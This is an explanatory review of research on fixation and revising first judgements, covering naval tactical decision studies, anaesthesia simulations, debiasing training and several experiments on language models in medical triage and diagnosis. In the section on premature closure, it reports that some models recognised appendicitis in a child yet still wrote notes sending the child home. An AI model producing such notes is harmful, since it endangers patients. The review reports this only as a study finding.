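Explaining evidence away is not always a mistake. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) analysed interviews with naval officers about nine incidents in which they had to decide whether to engage an unidentified contact. In one, an aircraft appeared close to a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, flew towards the ship, did not answer the radio, and then began to circle. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, thought the aircraft was hostile.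 To explain the circling and the lack of radar signals, he supposed that the aircraft's radar had broken.

The captain thought it was an American aircraft with a broken radio, flying the triangular pattern that friendly pilots used to identify themselves. The path barely resembled a triangle, so he had to assume that the pilot was "doing a spectacularly lousy job". Both men had explained away evidence that didn't fit. The captain preferred his own explanation because an attacker with a broken radar was unlikely to circle in plain view. He kept weapons ready in case he was wrong, but his explanation turned out to be correct.

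Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996) defend the habit of explaining away conflicting reports in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, a companion study for the Army. In many battles no explanation fits every report, so even the correct one requires some explaining away. They suggest counting the assumptions each explanation needs and asking how plausible those assumptions are. The *Vincennes* crew did not reach that stage, because nobody asked what would have to be true for an attacking F-14 to keep climbing as it approached.

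The argument is weaker because it relies on remembered incidents. The officers knew how each incident had ended when they described their reasoning, and a captain whose clever explanation had turned out to be wrong might have described the incident differently.

### Fixation and its opposite in the operating room

A simulated emergency lets researchers give many people the same misleading start and watch what they do. Jenny Rudolph studied 39 anaesthesia trainees who took over a simulated patient and then could not get enough air into the lungs. The breathing tube was blocked, but the early signs also suggested bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009) describe the results in *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving*.

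Eleven trainees became fixated. They settled on a plausible diagnosis, usually bronchospasm, and kept treating it although the patient did not improve. Another 17, the "diagnostic vagabonds", moved from one possible cause to the next without staying with any long enough to test it properly. Two more stalled and produced hardly any diagnoses or treatments.

The remaining nine formed a diagnosis quickly, tested it by acting on it, and moved on when the treatment failed. They were the most likely to solve the problem. Their early diagnosis was useful because they could use it to decide what to check and to predict what should happen next if it was right.

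If the same proportions held elsewhere, a remedy aimed only at fixation would miss the more common fault. Telling a vagabond to keep an open mind would not help and might make the wandering worse. However, this was one scenario with one hidden cause, and trainees may wander more than specialists do. The researchers also sorted the trainees by how they behaved during the emergency. The group that did best was defined by testing a diagnosis and moving on when it failed, which was much of what success required, so its result is not surprising.

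Vagabonds change their diagnosis often, but not because the evidence requires it, and they may pass over the right diagnosis as quickly as a wrong one. Counting how often people change their minds would therefore make the vagabonds look better than the trainees who found the blockage.

### Displays for and against a label

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Part of the programme redesigned commanders' displays. Tests with existing equipment had shown that even experienced officers periodically lost track of the situation in crowded coastal waters.

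The researchers built a prototype with several displays. One listed the evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions that each interpretation required. Another plotted a track's recent path and altitude, so that a commander could see a climb without remembering earlier readings or relying on someone to call out numbers. This plot went further than Admiral Crowe's proposal that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

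Eight expert teams worked through simulated scenarios, using either their usual system alone or that system with the prototype added. With the prototype, they needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early in a scenario, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These are good results for a small trial, but none of them directly measures whether a team corrected a wrong label. Teams that take more action against real threats might also take more action against airliners. The teams also received all the new displays at once, so the effect of the list of evidence can't be separated from that of the other displays. A display of altitude over time would help a crew that has not noticed the climb. The list of evidence should help more with misreading, if someone has filled it in fairly.

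One advantage of a display over a course is that people don't have to remember it, so its benefit should last as long as they keep looking at the screen. The trial was too short to show whether they would keep looking.

### Training officers to question a label

TADMUS also paid for training. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson wanted to help officers avoid two opposite mistakes. The *Vincennes* had fired on an airliner, while a year earlier the frigate USS *Stark* had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Training that only made officers more hesitant to fire would have made another *Vincennes* less likely but another *Stark* more likely.

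The course teaches a cycle called STEP. An officer builds a *story* around the current label, including what should already have happened and what should happen next. The officer then *tests* the story against the evidence, *evaluates* how far-fetched the assumptions it requires have become, and *plans* in case the story is wrong.

To find hidden assumptions, officers imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false, even though their observations are accurate. They explain how that could be, then assume that explanation is wrong too and look for another. They can also do the reverse, assuming that a doubtful label is correct and looking for ways the contrary evidence might fit it.

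In one incident from the interviews, an aircraft approached a cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low, with no radar signals and no IFF reply. Only its slow speed did not fit an attack. The anti-air warfare officer made himself look for a hostile explanation of that speed. A pilot searching for the ship by eye would not fly in a straight line. One who already knew where it was would fly directly at it, which this one did not. One searching by radar would give off signals. That left an attacker firing blind, which seemed unlikely, so the officer held fire and warned the aircraft by pointing a fire-control radar at it. The aircraft then turned on its transponder and identified itself as friendly.

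Officers also learn when not to do this. Under what Cohen and colleagues call the quick test, they should act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual or doubtful. Experienced officers judged the available time more precisely. Less experienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as the ship came within the listed range of the enemy's weapons, while experienced officers considered the range at which this enemy had fired in the past and what it would have to do before firing, such as changing altitude. An officer who estimates the time this way may be able to make one more observation without accepting much more risk.

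Two trials tested the course on serving officers with an average of nine and a half years in the military.

| | Surface Warfare Officers School | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 60 (40 trained, 20 controls) | 35, no control group |
| Training | 90 minutes, all on one day | Two two-hour sessions in a two-week programme |
| Practice | Class discussion of scenarios | Simulator, with feedback |
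| Effect on critical-thinking skills | Significant on some, a trend on the rest | Significant on all |
| Final test | Same day | Last session of the programme |

The simulation paused three times in each test so that officers could answer questions about one track. They had to assess its intent, list evidence that conflicted with an assessment, explain that evidence, suggest alternatives and describe what they would do next. In the shorter trial, the control group heard a lecture on problem solving, so that trial compared the training with other instruction rather than with no instruction. Everyone at the postgraduate school took the course, so some of the improvement there may have come from practice with the simulator.

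The tests show what officers can do when someone pauses the scenario and asks them for conflicting evidence, which nobody does on a ship. Participants could not send an IFF query, manoeuvre the ship or start a radio conversation, so the trials could not measure whether training made them seek new evidence. Both final tests came too soon after training to show whether the skills lasted.

### What an Army trial found about changing one's mind

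The Army version of the course took 90 minutes and concentrated on the crystal ball and on handling conflicting reports. Cohen and colleagues analysed results from 37 officers, 29 who had the training and eight controls. The officers read about an invasion of a fictional island and rated how far they agreed with several assessments. They then read more information about each assessment and rated it again. A retired lieutenant general's ratings served as the correct answers.

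Training made the officers' arguments more relevant. Among trained officers, 25% of statements neither supported nor opposed the assessment, compared with 39% among controls. The trained officers also produced more arguments and better ones on average, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The trained officers were significantly more accurate on two of the eight problems. If the training had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce two or more significant results about 6% of the time.

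One of these two results is also less impressive than it looks. On problem 14, which concerned whether the islanders would support an American force, the trained officers scored 4.321 out of 5 for accuracy and the controls 3.625. Their confidence scores, measured as distance from the middle of the rating scale, were 0.679 and 1.375. In each group the two scores add up to exactly 5, so the general's own answer must have been the midpoint, "don't know", and the trained officers came closer to it by being less sure. A course that simply made people doubtful would have produced the same accuracy score. Still, being less sure may well have been the right response, and the general had predicted before the analysis that this problem would show the largest benefit.

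Problem 12 gives better evidence because doubting the assessment would have lowered an officer's score. The general strongly agreed with the assessment both before and after the new information. The untrained officers who agreed at first became less favourable, and untrained officers overall changed their ratings about twice as much as trained officers did. By the general's standard, training had kept some officers from wrongly revising their ratings.

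On problem 10 the effect went the other way. Untrained officers tended to read the new information as support for whatever they already thought, and trained officers did so significantly less. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the course taught officers to judge explanations better and did not simply push them towards keeping or dropping a label. A good remedy should do this, but the conclusion rests on only eight controls, who also came from a different base and had served about three years longer on average. The general's ratings are also an uncertain measure of the truth, since across the problems they correlated only moderately (0.54) with a second expert's.

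The researchers did not retest the officers later, and they acknowledged that people might forget the methods just when they needed them. After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley recommended long practice with experienced mentors, which addresses the same concern.

### Considering the opposite, and whether the gains last

The crystal ball is a more elaborate version of the instruction to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested that instruction in *Considering the Opposite* on students with strong views about the death penalty, who evaluated research on whether it deters murder. Urging students to be fair and unbiased had little effect. Other students had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and they no longer favoured the research that suited their views.

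Arkes and Kajdasz (2011) write in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior* that research suggests knowing about an error of judgement is not enough to avoid it. People also need something specific to do. According to Cohen and colleagues, an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reduced overconfidence by making people search for reasons they might be wrong.

Asking people for arguments against an anchor can reduce its effect, even when they know the subject. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and suggested either a high or a low price before asking what it was worth. The two groups' average estimates differed by about 1,000 marks. When the researchers also asked for arguments against the suggested price, the difference fell to about 350 marks. The anchor still had some effect, and the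 experiment did not test judgment under the stress of combat.

Evidence on how long such gains last comes mostly from outside the armed forces. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session on several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, using either a video or a computer game with practice and feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months later. The videos had smaller immediate effects, of at least 19%, which also lasted. The tests used the kinds of question that the training had covered, so they show that people remembered the lesson but not whether they would apply it to an unfamiliar problem.

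Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed that doubt in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the solution that merely confirmed the obvious hypothesis. However, the students worked on paper and had time to reread the evidence, which a crew with one minute to decide does not have.

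## Experiments that give language models evidence step by step

Researchers can run a language model through the same case hundreds of times, adding, deleting or reordering evidence, and each run starts with no memory of the last. Most of these experiments use medical diagnosis, because findings arrive in a natural order and experts can usually agree on the right answer. A diagnosis made partway through a case is a first label, and researchers can check whether it improves as more findings arrive.

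### A triage label that stops improving

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse asks what is wrong, measures vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and assigns an urgency level. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this task: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

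The models first saw complete hospital records and then conversations between a nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from the same records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model chose a level at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming). The others came after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

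The researchers scored agreement with the true level using quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(chance)

Here *D*(observed) is the average squared distance between the model's level and the true one, and *D*(chance) is the average expected if the model's levels were shuffled at random among the patients. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Because the distance is squared, confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing neighbouring levels. If the patients are spread evenly over the five levels, a judge who also uses the levels evenly, and is one level off for 40% of patients and right for the rest, scores 0.9. A judge who always answers "3" scores 0, despite never being more than two levels off.

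The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on complete records. In the simulated conversations, they scored between 0.32 and 0.47 after the first four turns and between 0.33 and 0.46 at the end. No model improved reliably between the first checkpoint and the last, and the two Qwen models got reliably worse. The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3, and all of them underrated the most urgent patients.

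The results on the clinician-written conversations were similar but much less certain. Scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64 after four turns and from 0.48 to 0.63 at the end. With only 50 conversations, the data for Claude are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.24.

Srirag and colleagues also tried turning on the models' reasoning mode, asking for a step-by-step plan, and taking a majority vote over five answers. When the models saw every turn of the simulated conversations, the plain prompt still scored highest for all six.

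### Whether the opening fixes the label

The researchers concluded that the models anchor on the chief complaint. However, every checkpoint used a new prompt that left out the model's earlier label, so seeing that label can't explain why the scores levelled off.

The researchers altered the simulated conversations to find out what the label depended on. The table gives the range of score changes across the six models.

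| Alteration | Change after four turns | Change with every turn shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the pairs of turns | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Delete the opening four turns | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Move the opening four turns to the end | Same as deleting them | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| Delete half of the later turns | About 0 | −0.01 to +0.01 |

When the opening was moved to the end, the final scores returned to about where they had been in the original order. This suggests that the content of the chief complaint matters as well as its position, since an effect of position alone should have changed the final scores. The shuffling results also support this interpretation. Shuffling lowered the scores at the first checkpoint, where the model saw four turns from random parts of the conversation, but made almost no difference once the model could read everything.

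These are average scores, so reordering could still have changed individual patients' labels in ways that cancelled out. But the test gives little support to the idea that the first words determine the label regardless of their content.

Deleting the opening from the full conversation lowered scores by at most 0.09, and deleting half of the later turns barely lowered them. One likely reason is that the conversations are repetitive, so most parts seem to have led the models to much the same mediocre label. When the researchers asked the models to infer the chief complaint from the later turns alone, the answers were fairly close to the real one.

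### Rising surprisal

A model can become more or less sure of a label without changing it. Srirag and colleagues tracked this with surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true level. Surprisal is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 2.30 at 10%.

The researchers could read these probabilities for the four Gemma and Qwen models. On the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose at every checkpoint, by a total of 0.74 to 1.82, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the true level by about two to six.

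When asked to list warning signs in the later turns, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 per patient in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. The researchers therefore argue that models extract the later evidence but fail to integrate it, so their belief moves away from the right answer.

Growing confidence alone could also produce the rise in surprisal. As an invented example, suppose a model labels half its patients correctly and goes from 90% to 99% sure of every label without changing any, and that when a label is wrong, the true level gets all the remaining probability. Surprisal then falls by about 0.1 for the correctly labeled patients and rises by 2.3 for the others, an average increase of 1.1. The larger Gemma model seems to fit this pattern, since it had both the best agreement and the highest surprisal on the simulated conversations.

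Either way, the models used the evidence incorrectly, because it should have lowered their confidence in the wrong labels. The pattern was weaker on the clinician-written conversations, where surprisal rose for three models but fell for the smaller Gemma.

### Why waiting would not have been enough

In another test, the judge could at each checkpoint commit to a level or wait for more of the conversation. On 50 simulated conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while three clinicians scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94. The clinicians usually waited longer than the models.

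Waiting longer before committing would probably not have closed the gap, because the same models did no better when they had to read whole conversations than they did after four turns. The clinicians also made much better use of what they read. They were not especially senior, with between three months and two years of emergency experience. All three became co-authors of the paper, but they saw neither the true levels nor the models' answers.

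The six models agreed with one another far more than with the truth, with agreement between pairs averaging 0.71 to 0.73 on the simulated conversations. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as it was for the two Patriot batteries that both reported a missile.

### Stopping before the evidence arrives

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built a test in which stopping too soon matters much more. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. On every turn, a model received one new finding and could either wait or end the case by choosing one of ten listed diagnoses. They prompted the model to wait until the evidence pointed to only one diagnosis, and then to answer at once.

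Three other models marked the earliest point where the evidence was sufficient, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. Reviewers with medical backgrounds judged the annotations accurate in 94% of 200 sampled cases. On average, the evidence became sufficient at about the 21st finding.

Nine models from the Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek families answered before that point in 16% to 99% of cases. The worst, Qwen3-8B, was right in only 10% of its early answers, about the same as guessing among ten options. The two Kimi models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also made the opposite mistake, reaching the end of the evidence without answering in about a third of cases.

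The researchers then took the cases in which a model had given a wrong early answer and showed the same model the evidence up to the sufficient point, in a new context without its earlier answer. In 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, the model now ranked the correct diagnosis first. Its early errors in those cases came from answering before the evidence arrived, since it could interpret the evidence once it had it. In the remaining cases the model was still wrong, which suggests that it misread the findings or lacked the medical knowledge.

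A second experiment made the models wait until they had sufficient evidence. Whenever a model tried to answer earlier, the software removed the answer from the conversation and sent the next finding. In the cases affected, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Waiting turned a right answer into a wrong or missing one in only 2% to 6% of these cases. An ordinary user couldn't apply this rule, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. Because the early answers were removed, the experiment also does not show whether a model would have corrected an answer it could still read.

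Reasoning mode made early answering worse. With it on, seven models answered too early in 94% to 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell for six of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 29%. More reasoning about the findings so far can't replace waiting for the next one, and here it seems to have made an early answer look justified.

### Order and misleading findings

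Feng and colleagues also rearranged the findings that came before the sufficient point. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, meaning that the model either gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders. Changing only the letters attached to the ten options changed 10% to 29% of outcomes, so some of the effect was general instability.

The order of the evidence seems to have affected when the models stopped more than the probabilities they assigned. When a model reached the sufficient point in both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities each time. The effect therefore differs from primacy and recency effects in people, where the order changes the judgement itself.

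In another test, the researchers inserted a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis. In one case, an X-ray had shown dye passing from a woman's reproductive tract into her bowel, which meant the two were connected. The researchers then added that her cervix was inflamed. Inflammation fits another diagnosis on the list, but it can't explain the dye.

The researchers compared strong and weak versions of such findings. When they inserted the finding after the evidence was sufficient, the strong version lowered the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis ranked first at the end by 4 to 18 percentage points more than the weak version did. Late insertions also moved belief at least as much as early ones. The median immediate shift towards the wrong diagnosis was 26 points just after the evidence became sufficient and 20 points near the start.

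That is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps its first label despite later evidence. It looks more like a risk of changing a correct label to a wrong one. The early and late findings are not exactly comparable, because the model had read different evidence by each point.

Finally, the researchers tried separating the diagnosis from the decision to submit it. The model proposed a diagnosis using a reference collection of findings that distinguish similar diseases. A separate call to the same model then reviewed the proposal and had to quote supporting passages from the patient's record. If the review failed, the system waited for more evidence.

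This raised accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. The largest gain, from 34% to 85%, was for Claude Opus 4.8. Without the system, it had left 60% of cases unanswered, so that gain came largely from answering more often rather than avoiding premature answers. In a smaller test, removing the reference collection lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, while removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9. Knowing which findings distinguish the candidates seems to have helped at least as much as the review.

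### Missing a second illness

In that test, the model received the findings whether or not it asked for them, but a doctor has to ask. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated patients with one to four illnesses. None of the models named the exact set of illnesses in more than 10% of interviews.

To test whether the opening findings mattered, the researchers created patients with two equally severe illnesses and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice, starting once with findings from one illness and once with findings from the other. GPT-5.6 identified the illness presented first about twice as often as the other. Each illness came first in one of the two interviews, so the difference can't come from one being easier to recognise.

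Kesmen and colleagues call this anchoring. But both illnesses were real, so the model was right to keep its first diagnosis. Its error was failing to add the second, although the prompt told it to keep investigating after finding one. When the opening included two symptoms that both illnesses could cause, GPT-5.6 found the second illness in 51% of interviews, up from 37%. It named both in only 32%, up from 27%.

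Another experiment separated collecting evidence from interpreting it. GPT-5.6 could ask up to 20 questions from a fixed menu about patients with one or two respiratory illnesses. A decision tree, a simple program trained on similar patients, also chose questions from this menu. The researchers then gave each set of answers to both GPT-5.6 and a simple statistical classifier. The table shows how often each identified exactly the right pair of illnesses.

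| Source of the evidence | GPT-5.6 makes the diagnosis | Statistical classifier makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | 14% | 46% |
| The decision tree's questions | 23% | 73% |
| The full record | 26% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 had trouble both choosing questions and making the diagnosis. When the same classifier made the diagnosis, the tree's questions led to the right pair much more often than GPT-5.6's, although the tree asked fewer than half as many. But even with the full record, GPT-5.6 found the right pair only about a quarter of the time, so poor questions were not its main problem. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on patients generated the same way as the test patients. Its 79% score shows that the record contained enough information to identify most pairs, but not that a doctor would have done as well.

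Stopping early cannot explain these failures. GPT-5.6 used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 interviews. In separate free-form interviews, the researchers made it keep asking questions after it would have stopped, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. When patients had two illnesses, it had correctly identified an average of 1.3 of the two after 20 questions.

Forced waiting helped in Feng and colleagues' study, where the models waited until decisive evidence arrived. It did not help GPT-5.6, which had to find its own evidence and often asked uninformative questions. More time helps only if the model uses it to get evidence that distinguishes the possible answers and can interpret that evidence.

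### The right disease without enough detail

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models revise a diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, they gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each model diagnosed the same patient three times, in rounds that went from a first clinic visit, through a hospital work-up, to detailed genetic results. In each round, the model could request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan.

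The results are weaker evidence of anchoring than they first appear. In 323 of the 630 model-case pairings, the first diagnosis was not fully correct, and 66% of those were still not fully correct in the final round. The researchers write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but their own figures give a ratio of about 1.3, since 49% of the correct diagnoses remained correct.

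The figures also count partly correct answers as incorrect, and the standard for a correct answer rose with each round. A model could get full marks for naming the right broad disease in the first round, then lose marks for the same answer in the last round because it omitted the genetic subtype. In one case of relapsed leukaemia, 26 of 29 initially correct diagnoses got worse by this measure. The models had successfully revised their diagnoses by recognising that an earlier bone marrow disorder had become acute myeloid leukaemia, but they had not given the full classification.

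Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the last. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models had become stuck at an initial level of detail rather than on a wrong disease. The level of detail can still matter a great deal to the patient, because the subtype helps determine the treatment.

The more direct explanation is that the models requested less information in the last round, when the genetic results became available. They requested only 26% of what was available in that round, compared with about 57% in each of the first two. Models that requested more also tended to score higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), though stronger models may be better at both requesting information and diagnosing.

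Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initially incorrect or incomplete diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. These counts are too small to rank the models precisely, but they show that a model can improve on its first diagnosis.

### Answering without enough information

At Stanford University, Handler, Bedi and Shah studied five models for *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026). In one test, they removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice medical questions and allowed the models to decline to answer. The models picked a wrong option 53% to 82% of the time.

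In another test, the models replied to 861 realistic health questions. On average, they answered 30% of them inappropriately, when they should have asked for more information, expressed doubt or sent the person to a doctor. When a question lacked important details but seemed harmless, the models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of cases, compared with 5% to 36% when it sounded urgent.

A prompt encouraging caution reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. On the altered multiple-choice questions, the average rate of wrong choices fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

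None of this measures resistance to revising a label. The researchers scored one response to each question and provided no further evidence afterwards, so the models never had a reason to change their answers. How readily a model answers may not predict whether it will correct a wrong label when it learns more.

"Premature closure" describes only part of what these experiments measured. A multiple-choice question with the right option removed can still contain all the evidence needed for a diagnosis. A model that picks one of the remaining options accepts an answer that doesn't fit, and more evidence might not prevent that mistake.

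Handler and colleagues also used 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis and wrote the notes anyway, so a method that only improved their diagnoses would not have helped.

### Information spread over several turns

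These studies leave open whether receiving information in pieces is itself harmful. Laban and colleagues examined this in *LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversation*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper. According to Braitsch and colleagues' summary, models did significantly worse when an instruction was spread over several turns than when they received the equivalent instruction all at once. The models made early assumptions and failed to recover from them.

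Interaction also lowered scores in the newer medical studies, but these studies are not direct replications. In *CLIMB*'s main test, GPT-5.6's lists of illnesses overlapped with the true ones by an average of 46% when it had the full record and 29% when it had to interview the patient. But it also ended up with less evidence when it interviewed, so the drop reflects both the conversation itself and the questions it never asked.

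The experiment on respiratory illnesses provides a better test. Kesmen and colleagues took the answers GPT-5.6 had collected in its own interviews and gave them back to it as a single list in a new prompt. If the back-and-forth had caused the errors, the list should have helped. Instead, the share of patients it diagnosed correctly fell slightly, from 17% to 14% for those with two illnesses and from 36% to 33% for those with one.

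The triage results also suggest that turn-by-turn delivery is not the only cause. At the last checkpoint, the models read the whole conversation in a single prompt and still scored far lower than they did on the records. Conversations and records differ in wording and organisation, and these differences alone may have made the evidence harder to use.

Laban and colleagues studied instructions, not medical findings, so neither result refutes theirs. The list experiment used one model and drew its questions from a menu, leaving less room for the early assumptions they describe. In these medical tests, though, the larger losses came from evidence that the models either never obtained or interpreted poorly.

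## Experiments on why a model keeps its own first answer

The models in the triage test and in Feng and colleagues' forced-waiting experiment could not see their own earlier answers. Measuring the effect of seeing an earlier answer requires two sets of runs that differ only in whether the model can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mostly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

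### Hiding the first answer

Gemma first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question, reported another model's choice and accuracy (from 50% to 100%), and asked for a final answer. The researchers invented the other model, so they could make it agree with Gemma, disagree or offer no opinion. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half the runs and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

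The researchers measured Gemma's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the two options, which they rescaled to match how often it was right. People who state their confidence remember doing so, which can affect what they say next. With a model, researchers can prevent this by leaving the rating out of the next prompt.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of runs when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The table shows the results when the adviser disagreed.

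| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% |

Showing Gemma 3 12B its own first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer added no information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

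They also found that the models gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required. A drop that large would take the model in the example to 37%, and it would switch. Even when the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. It gave agreeing advice almost the correct weight.

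"Criticism" only loosely describes the advice in runs where the first answer was hidden, because the model could not see that the advice contradicted that answer. The large drop in those runs looks more like too much trust in the adviser. But opposing advice also had about twice the effect it should have had when the answer was visible, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing it.

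The same experiment can show both stubbornness and overreaction, because seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence in it without justification, while opposing advice lowers that confidence too much. Which effect is stronger depends on the model. When the models could see their own answers and the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its answer was 9 points too high on average, and GPT-4o's was 25 points too low.

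### Whether it matters who gave the answer

A model might keep a visible answer simply by copying it. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of runs and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it was still processing the question.

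In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma switching in 33% of runs when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive for self-consistency. Their intervention shows that attribution affects switching, but the drive is a conjecture. The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is another reason to discount its answer.

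A model can repeat its first answer even when it cannot see that answer. With its first answer hidden and no advice given, GPT-4o chose the same answer 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared answers given immediately with answers given after full reasoning, and found that the reasoning often reproduced a wrong immediate answer. The researchers attribute this to a preference that exists before the model starts to reason. If they are right, hiding a label from an agent would not prevent it from choosing the same label again.

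Nobody appears to have repeated the hidden-answer experiment on models released in 2026, but newer studies have tested related behaviour. According to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models follow Bayes' rule fairly well but discount weak evidence that contradicts an earlier, stronger signal. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models a conclusion and then information that weakened it. GPT-5-mini recognised the weakening in 95% of cases but gave the correct revised answer in only 20%. The order of the questions contributed to this, since models did better on both questions when they had to say whether the conclusion still held before judging the new information.

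### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for entrenchment without needing to know the right answers. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and is about to learn whether it happened. The forecaster's belief has an 80% chance of rising by 20 points and a 20% chance of falling by 80, so the expected change is zero. The expected change is also zero when the evidence is weaker, because a rational forecaster who expected to become more confident on average should already be more confident. Mathematicians use the word "martingale" for a quantity whose expected change is always zero.

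He and colleagues fit a straight line to a model's beliefs across many questions:

Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *M* × *b* + *ε*

Here *b* is the belief before reasoning, Δ*b* is the change in belief afterwards, *β*₀ is a constant and *ε* is the error. The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If *M* is positive, high beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than low ones, whatever the evidence.

In this invented example, two reasoners start with the same beliefs about four questions.

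| Belief before | Change for reasoner A | Change for reasoner B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 points | +10 points |
| 40% | −5 points | −10 points |
| 60% | +5 points | −10 points |
| 80% | +10 points | +10 points |

The slope, *M*, is the sum of each change times the distance of its starting belief from the average (here 50%), divided by the sum of the squared distances. For A, the first sum is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07 and the second is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so *M* is 0.35. B changes more in total, but its products sum to zero, so *M* is 0.

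He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The models reasoned step by step. These are the scores per step without any special instruction:

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
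| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
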